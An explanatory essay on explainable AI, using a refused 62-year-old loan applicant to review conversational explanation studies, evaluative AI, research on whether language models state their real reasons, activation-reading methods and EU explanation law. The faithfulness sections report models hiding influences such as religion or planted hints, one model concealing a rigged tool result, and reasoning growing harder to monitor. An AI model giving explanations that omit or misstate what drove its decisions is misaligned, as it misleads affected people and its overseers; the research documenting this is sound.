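If the refused applicant asked about the right feature, she would learn what her notice left out. Several research groups have built systems that let people ask such questions in conversation, hoping to help them judge decisions better. Experiments with these systems have given mixed results. In one, people who chatted with a language model about loan advice were more likely than any other group to accept wrong advice.

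### What people want to know when they ask why

The case for dialogue starts from how people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw it from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

A contrastive explanation tells someone why one thing happened instead of another. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that it must cite a difference between the two cases. If the 62-year-old asks why the lender refused her but approved her 45-year-old colleague, who has the same income and savings, the answer is her age, because her low savings don't distinguish her from him. If she asks why the lender approved a neighbour of her own age with savings of 25,000, the answer is her savings. The notice, "your savings are below 20,000", explains the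 difference between her and the neighbour, but she may not have asked about that.

Explanations are selective because people expect to hear only one or two causes. The most useful causes to mention are relevant to the question and new to the listener, so the feature with the largest score is not always the best choice. Explanations are also social because the two sides work out in conversation what the listener already knows and what still puzzles her. A lender that sends everyone the same notice has to guess in advance what each applicant knows and needs explained.

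Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that whoever chooses the explanation can steer the listener, for example by giving a plausible reason that discourages her from contesting the decision. They therefore want people to be able to argue about whether a decision is justified, as well as ask for information about it.

### One conversation about a refused loan

Suppose the applicant, who has savings of 12,000, can question a system that answers by running the lender's rule. The rule requires savings of 20,000, but only from people aged 60 or over.

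A loan applicant first asks why the lender refused her, and the system answers that her savings are too low. This gives her one reason, which the lender's software selected.

She asks the system what "savings" means and learns that it is the total in her bank accounts on the day she applied, which must be at least 20,000. Now she knows which figure to check. If she has another 9,000 in an account that the lender overlooked, she has found an error that changes the decision.

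Next she asks why the system approved her colleague, who has the same income and savings, but not her. Because their savings are the same, the system can't cite savings and has to give her age as the reason. But her colleague may differ from her in other ways, such as how long he has been in his job, so she asks what would happen if she were 45 and everything else in her file stayed the same. The system runs the altered file and approves it, which confirms that her age made the difference.

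She accepts the explanation when she asks what "savings" means and wants only to understand it, but her question about being 45 tests it, because a refusal would have shown that age was not the reason. The philosopher Douglas Walton similarly distinguished a dialogue that explains something from an examination that checks whether the explanation succeeded, as Sokol and Flach (2020) note in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. A question such as "Are you sure my age didn't matter?" sounds like a test but may bring only reassurance, whereas rerunning her file with a different age produces a decision. She needed only one rerun because she knew which feature to change, but finding an unknown one can take hundreds.

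### Systems that answer questions

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, which explains a decision tree's loan decisions and lets users ask questions by voice or keyboard. "Why?" returns the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. "Why despite?" returns one that leaves out features the user names, and "Why given?" returns one that includes them. A user can repeat these questions to go through every counterfactual the system can find. "What if?" returns the decision for an altered application. In their example, an applicant with an income of £750 learns that he would have got the loan with an income above £1,000. He asks for a reason other than his income and type of employment, and learns that paying off his two existing loans would also have been enough.

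With such a system, the 62-year-old could ask for a reason other than her savings and learn that her age also affected the decision. The lender would no longer have sole control over which true counterfactual she saw, unless it had blocked questions about age. The answers come from the decision tree, so they are true of the model, but each one reveals one of the model's thresholds.

Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 17 people at an AI conference and a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and found the tailored explanations more useful than the default one. The most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong, the part of dialogue Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted most.

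*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* sets out formal rules for which questions may follow which answers. In its main example, a program identifies a beer as a Blanche because its colour is pale and its bitterness is low. The user can ask what bitterness is, which values count as high, and why the beer isn't a stout, or request a different explanation. The researchers recorded 60 conversations about beers, basketball players and thyroid disease, averaging about seven minutes each. People asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactuals they received, which supports Miller's point that the first explanation is often not the one a person wants.

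Nearly all the conversations ended with the user accepting the prediction. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the researchers showed only correct predictions, so nobody could catch a wrong one. The program that guessed basketball players' positions was right just 54% of the time in testing. One participant who questioned it wrote that "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". The rules included no question about the program's accuracy, though another participant suggested adding one.

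Other systems let people ask questions in their own words. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, translates typed questions into commands that run the model and its explanation methods. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) report in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* that it translated at most 76.8% of questions correctly. Their own assistant, which explains predictions of heart disease, uses a general-purpose language model to choose among twenty functions, such as finding a counterfactual or retrieving a patient's record. Separate software prints the results in fixed templates without passing them to the language model. This keeps patients' data away from the company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misreporting an explanation. The language model can still choose the wrong function, but the user can see which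 functions it chose.

### Five ways to explain the same loan advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people decide when to follow an AI's advice. In the study, 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven features such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

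The participants were in five groups of about 61. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a way to try out altered files. A third used the same tools through a chat with preset buttons. A fourth used a version of this chat that steered them towards the three features they had named as reasons for their own first decision. The fifth could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. The assistant picked the tools and put their results into words.

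| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Right first decisions kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
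| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Participants made the right decision 64.5% of the time on average, less than the 70% they would have scored by always following the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group that saw only the advice, and were significantly worse at keeping a right decision when the advice was wrong. The language-model group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group. The button chat did help people accept right advice more often than the advice alone did, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

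Because each decision had only two options, these averages also imply how often people ended up agreeing with right and wrong advice. Without explanations, they agreed with about 76% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The figures were about 86% and 85% with the dashboard, and about 87% and 93% with the language model. Only three of the ten pieces of advice were wrong, so a few deceptive cases could have greatly affected these figures. Still, there is no sign that any of the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

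The detailed results from He and colleagues only weakly support their summary's claim that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. People who used the button chat rated their understanding slightly higher than dashboard users did, but the difference was not significant. Users of the dashboard and the two scripted chats reported higher trust than the advice-only group on one of three scales, a scale of how understandable and predictable the system seemed. Trust did not differ significantly between dashboard and chat users on any of the three.

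### An illusion of understanding

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Someone who has asked several questions and received fluent answers may feel she knows how the system works and stop checking its advice. Participants who rated their understanding and trust more highly tended to overrely more. The language-model group also scored worst on the experiment's one objective measure of understanding.

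That measure doesn't separate understanding the AI from agreeing with it. The researchers asked people which three features had mattered most to their own decisions, then compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of the features for the AI. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. A more direct test would be to have people rate their understanding of the system and then predict its decisions about new applicants. High ratings with poor predictions would be good evidence of an illusion. He and colleagues did not run such a test, so the illusion is their interpretation rather than something they measured.

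Other explanations fit the results too. People who generally trust automated systems gave higher ratings for understanding and also followed the advice more often, so that trust could explain much of the link between understanding and following advice. The language-model group spent nearly three times as long on the experiment as the advice-only group, and may have grown tired and stopped disagreeing with the advice. Fluent prose may also persuade people without giving them a sense of understanding. The researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan, so its results need repeating.

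Whatever the cause, the experiment is a reason to be careful about making such assistants more agreeable. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) suggests that qualities such as likeability, empathy and responsiveness may shape how people receive explanations in conversation and act on them. Designers who improve those qualities should also check whether people accept more wrong advice as a result.

### Where conversation has helped

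*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, including the study of TalkToModel, in which people who used conversational systems found answers about a model faster and understood it better than people who used static displays. According to He and colleagues, most participants in the TalkToModel study also preferred the conversational system and performed better with it.

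Kruschel and colleagues' own experiment found no such benefit. They asked 42 people with experience of business decisions to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. Everyone saw a model's prediction and graphs of how each feature affected it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, which produced odd patterns such as higher predicted rentals in high winds. During a practice round, half the participants could question a chat assistant and half could read a fixed list of questions and answers. All participants then made new predictions without the assistant or the list.

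Both groups beat the model, whose predictions were off by 121 bicycles on average. The chat group was off by 101 and the other group by 98. The chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, but an experiment with 42 people can easily miss a moderate effect. Participants made only modest use of the help. In the practice round they also learned how far off each prediction had been, which may have taught them more than either kind of explanation.

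Conversation may be most useful for people who don't know where to look. Barbu and colleagues had five people with healthcare backgrounds use both their assistant and a dashboard with the same explanations. Participants found the assistant easier to start with and liked that its answers stuck to one patient. The dashboard let them see that patient's result next to the model's general behaviour. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two. In a larger study that Barbu and colleagues describe, 30 health professionals reported that conversation gave them a clearer understanding of a model for diabetes risk, but the researchers did not compare conversation with a dashboard.

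### Evidence for and against a person's own view

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks most systems interact with people in the wrong way, because they start by telling them what to do. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

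Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". The argument for it is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, while experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence for and against those that remain. Explaining the recommendation does little to help someone who disagrees with it, because the explanation gives no reasons why her own answer might be right. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that a person is accountable for and has time to consider.

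Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*,

> weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. If half of the borrowers who repay own their homes, compared with a quarter of those who default, then owning a home is evidence for repayment, with a weight of log 2.

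In one experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's recommendation and the evidence about that price. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The model was wrong about half the houses.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence with the recommendation hidden | Evidence on every price |
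|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |

Hiding the recommendation made people agree less with the model whether it was right or wrong. Showing the evidence on every price reduced agreement with wrong answers just as much, but people still chose most of the right ones. They also did significantly better on a score that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong. In this experiment, unlike the loan experiment, an explanation helped people tell good answers from bad.

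The advantage may depend on how often the model is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right nine times in ten, those who saw the recommendation would get at least 74% of the prices right, while those who saw all the evidence would get at most 73%. Evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up in which people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence on every price judged one high-priced house to be medium-priced, as the evidence suggested.

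*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In its experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against had the worst average score of the five groups, though the differences were not significant. They also took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people without help. Only 63% opened the evidence in every round, so people may like this kind of help more in theory than in practice. When those offered the evidence described their reasoning, they mentioned about half as many of the strangers' characteristics as people without help did, which suggests that they did less of the thinking themselves.

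The difference between the two experiments may come from the number of options. With only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so people can work out what the model would recommend. With three, they can see that two prices are about equally well supported. Kornowicz's participants also had to click to see the evidence and made only four estimates each.

None of these experiments fully tested Miller's idea. Kornowicz, like Le and colleagues, gave people evidence on every option without first asking what they thought. The study by He and colleagues did ask first, and its steered chat then covered the reasons people had given, but it also showed them the AI's recommendation. The steered chat did no better than the ordinary button chat.

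A loan officer reviewing the 62-year-old's complaint would not have to think of asking about her age if the system showed all the evidence for and against approving her. The lender's rule counts her age against her, so a full list of the evidence against approval would have to include it.

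## Do language models give the real reasons for their decisions?

A lender could hand the 62-year-old's application to a language model instead of a fixed rule. The model would refuse the loan and write a paragraph of reasons, probably a better one than most lenders send. But the reasons it gives may not describe the process that produced the decision.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. If someone asks it why it refused a loan, it may well write what a careful loan officer would write about such a file. Traces of the calculation behind the refusal may influence the wording, but the model does not retrieve that calculation to write its explanation. LIME and SHAP at least run the model on altered inputs before they score a feature.

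### Reasoning before a decision and justification after it

A model's written reasoning can influence its decision only if the model writes it before deciding, because the model calculates each new word from all the words before it. Researchers call this earlier reasoning a chain of thought. If it includes "savings of 12,000 are low for this loan", that sentence becomes part of the input for the decision. Many recent models write long chains of thought before they answer, often in a separate section that the recipient doesn't see.

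Reasoning written before the decision is therefore better evidence, but it can still be a rationalisation. The model may already lean towards refusal when it starts to write, and then justify refusing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, that reasoning may leave out some of what the model uses.

A model's final answer can leave out even more than its reasoning does. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions and found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but left them out of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in reasoning models that anyone can download. An applicant who receives only the final letter may therefore learn less about the decision than the lender could from the reasoning on file.

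### Influences that the reasons leave out

The usual test for such omissions adds a cue to the input and looks for it in the stated reasons:

1. Run the model on a file and record its decision.
2. Add something that ought not to matter, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the decision changed.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases cite the cue as a reason.

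Arcuschin and colleagues automated this test for job applications, loans and university admissions. One language model read 30 files for each task and suggested features that might sway a decision. Another program then wrote two versions of each file, one with the feature and one without. The researchers called a feature an unstated influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if no more than 30% of the explanations for changed decisions cited it.

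Researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that all seven had influences on their decisions that their reasoning didn't mention. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although every financial detail stayed the same. Religion never appeared in the reasoning. The ratio of debt to income was described as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other. Either explanation would look sensible to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

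Language models can answer the same file differently on different runs, so a single changed decision is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed rule. The researchers therefore counted changes in both directions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. That figure and its reported significance imply roughly 350 changed decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority version and 130 against it. Chance would have split them about evenly. Only 12.4% of the explanations in these cases cited religion.

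The unstated influences shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Sex affected hiring decisions in five of the seven models and loan decisions in five, always in favour of women. The effects of race always favoured minorities. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more likely to approve loan applicants who seemed proficient in English. A two-point effect would lead a lender with 500,000 applicants a year to approve 10,000 more of them if every file listed a woman than if every file listed a man.

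Some of these influences may be legitimate, and others may come from faults in the altered files. An automatic check discarded 42% of the proposed features, mostly to avoid such faults, but it cannot have caught them all. To test the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method detected 85% of these planted preferences. When the instructions told the model to state its preference openly, the method never wrongly flagged that preference as unstated.

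Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, Grok often noted a demographic detail and dismissed it as irrelevant, which the study counts as a mention. If a model wrote "her age is not a factor" but refused a woman a loan because of her age, the study would not count the explanation as misleading. The study may therefore undercount misleading explanations.

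Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. QwQ-32B's loan decisions had as many unstated influences as those of a related model without that training. All seven models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may differ for later models.

### The older tests with planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)", then asked a new question. The models often switched to "(A)" and wrote reasoning that defended it on other grounds. Biasing cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the explanations almost never mentioned the cues.

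Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a similar test on models trained to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

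Such percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic grader counted 69.7% of explanations as faithful and another counted 82.6%. The graders' results differed most for hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that faithfulness also depends on where and how the cue is given.

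The tests also work less well as models improve, because crude hints change fewer of the better models' answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal. If a hint never changes a model's answer, the test has no cases to score, but the model's explanations may still be poor. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by using features that real applications contain.

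### Predicting the next decision from the explanation

Another test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether someone who reads an explanation can predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. An explanation that gives the model's real criteria should make these predictions more accurate.

Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the lender's rule, which requires savings of 20,000 only from applicants aged 60 or over. The model refuses the 62-year-old, who has a high enough income but savings of 12,000, and explains that her savings are below 20,000. An observer who knows her file and the refusal predicts the model's decisions on four altered versions of her file, first without the explanation and then with it.

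| Change to her file | Model's decision | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 25,000 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Income of 45,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Savings of 15,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Age 45 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The observer gets two of four right without the explanation and three of four with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

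> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Here the gain is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 50%. An explanation that gave both conditions would have let the observer predict all four decisions, for a gain of 100%. An explanation that doesn't improve the observer's predictions scores zero, and one that makes them worse scores below zero. Her notice scores 50% even though it leads the observer to the wrong prediction on the only file that tests the role of age.

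The study applied this measure to 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The altered inputs came from the same records and differed in at most two features, which avoided describing people who could not exist. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs.

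Explanations improved observers' predictions for all 18 models, with average gains of 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Written reasoning led to the same conclusion as explanations meant for users. The average gain ranged from 42.8% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

About 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations misled every observer, as did 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, although the principle it had cited seemed to apply there too.

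No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model randomly gives different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated this limit by running two models many times. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for an observer given its explanations. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than randomness.

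### What the better predictions do and don't establish

An explanation might help an observer just because it contains sensible ideas about the subject, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in every case, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

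A model with no access to the original model's internal workings could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Only the remaining tenth is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

These results are compatible with the unstated influences in hiring and lending. An explanation can give a model's main criteria, which settle most cases, and omit a minor one. If an applicant's sex changes 3 decisions in 100, an observer who doesn't know this loses at most three percentage points of accuracy in predicting the model's decisions, even on a test that switches the applicant's sex in every file. That loss will barely change a measure based on average accuracy, but the people affected may have a discrimination claim.

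The study checked whether models were less faithful about protected features. When models predicted income, changes to education or occupation made badly misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex, race or age did not. This suggests that many failures come from difficulty describing complicated criteria, not mainly from hiding prejudice, though an applicant can't tell which kind of failure affected her.

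The observers were language models. People may use explanations less well, especially since fluent explanations can lead them to follow wrong advice more often. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested human users, who predicted a model's behaviour before and after reading its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes their findings as positive too.

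A lender could use the test as a routine check on the model's letters. It could show a letter to someone who hasn't seen the model's other decisions and ask them to predict what the model would decide if details in the applicant's file were changed. The changes should include features the letter doesn't mention, such as age and sex.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model can also look for reasons that it never wrote down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model processes words internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training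 rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network contribute to an answer, supported this account. A user who read only the reply would have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

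The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more often correct than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anyone can check claims about the input against the text, but it is harder to check claims about what the model was doing with that input.

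Even an accurate description may show only that the model represented a fact. The 62-year-old's age is in her file, so a description could mention it even if it didn't affect the refusal. To test whether a fact affected the output, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, while its background instructions revealed a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit back into activation values and added these to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

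If a lender already suspects that age matters, rerunning the file with a different age is simpler and more reliable than an internal reading. Internal readings are more useful when nobody knows what to suspect. They might point to an applicant's writing style or religion, which staff could then test by changing it in the file. But the method takes a lot of computation, since each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and only someone with access to the model's internal numbers can use it.

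Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, spent years aiming for a full account of their mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

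Lindsey also says that written explanations may become less informative because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A loan decision is a short task compared with problems that take pages of working, so a capable model may need to write very little to make it.

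### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists found similar failures in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

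In another of their examples, which resembles the hiring cases, students read a file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and then judged her. The experimenters varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them were mostly inaccurate, except when they judged her intelligence. Their accounts closely matched guesses by other people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements using shared theories about what usually influences such judgements, rather than by observing their own thinking.

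The experiment with swapped explanations tested much the same thing in language models, and found that a model's report on its own decision was slightly better than an outsider's guess. The tasks and scoring were quite different from those used with people, so this result doesn't show that models know their reasons better than people do.

Critics found problems with the evidence about people. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that each participant usually saw only one version of the material, while the experimenters measured influence by comparing groups who saw different versions. A student who read only about an applicant who had spilled coffee could not have known how she would have rated the same woman without the spill. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings example. If shoppers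 looked at the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before, position affected only the order of the comparisons. They may have chosen the last pair because it seemed slightly better at the time, and been right to deny that they chose it for its position.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports about their thinking depends on when and how they give them. People who say aloud what they are attending to during a task can be fairly accurate, whereas people who explain themselves afterwards often have to reconstruct their reasons. It seems sensible to apply the same distinction to language models, because reasoning written before a decision could at least have affected it. But a person thinking aloud and a model writing a chain of thought may have little else in common, so evidence about people can't settle how far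 to believe a model's stated reasoning.

Smith and Miller's objection partly applies to models too, since a model that explains one refusal has been given only one version of the file. But the lender can make the comparison by running the model on the 62-year-old's file a hundred times with her real age and a hundred times with a younger one. This is harder to do with a loan officer who has already refused her, because the officer will remember the first file when the second one arrives.

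## Who can check an explanation on the decision subject's behalf?

The 62-year-old can't rerun her own file with a younger age, and the lender has little reason to do it for her. But she may have a legal right to a fuller explanation, and an authority or a court may be able to examine the model on her behalf. Cryptographers have worked out how a lender could prove some things about an explanation while keeping its model secret.

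### The right to an explanation in European data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

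Neither GDPR article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and scholars disagreed about how much that mattered. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some found only a very limited right to be informed, while others found a full right to an explanation. The EU's highest court took up the question in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

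### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand where her score came from.

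CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since losing the case. She went to court again, and the judges noticed that the information she had received seemed to be false. It included a score showing very good credit standing, but the phone company had refused her for poor credit. CK could see this contradiction herself, but most people who receive an explanation don't get such a clue.

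The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, for example if every age from 60 to 69 counts equally.

CK could use these to recalculate her own score. But many formulas would produce the same score for one person, so she couldn't tell whether the agency had used this one. The expert therefore also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A false formula would be much less likely to fit a whole year of scores.

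The Vienna court asked the EU court whether CK was entitled to enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. It pointed out that otherwise a company could send false information and the right would be worthless.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does not meet that standard. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

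CK gained less ability to check the explanation. She can verify that her personal data are correct, and the agency must explain why its reassuring score differed from the result that led to the refusal. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list or require an explanation to contain enough information for its recipient to test it.

Under the GDPR, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person affected by the decision may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy.

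An authority with these powers could compare an explanation with the model. The judgment does not oblige it to do so in every case, and CK's experience shows that an official body may accept a poor explanation. The case then went back to Vienna. More than five years after CK won an enforceable judgment, the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

The ruling would help the 62-year-old if her lender were in the EU. Her notice, "your savings are below 20,000", resembles the kind of explanation the judges thought could be sufficient. But she can't learn from it that the lender also used her age, so it seems to fall short of the ruling even though it is true. If she asked which data the lender had used, an honest answer would include her date of birth and give her a reason to ask how it mattered. A dishonest lender could leave it out, and she couldn't discover that without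 help from someone who had access.

Lawyers are not sure that current explanation methods meet the GDPR's standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's credit decisions, including SHAP scores and contrastive examples. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied. The experts' opinions depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is also how the EU court approached the question.

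### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when software makes a recommendation and a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank that uses the system owes the applicant the explanation, even if another company built the system.

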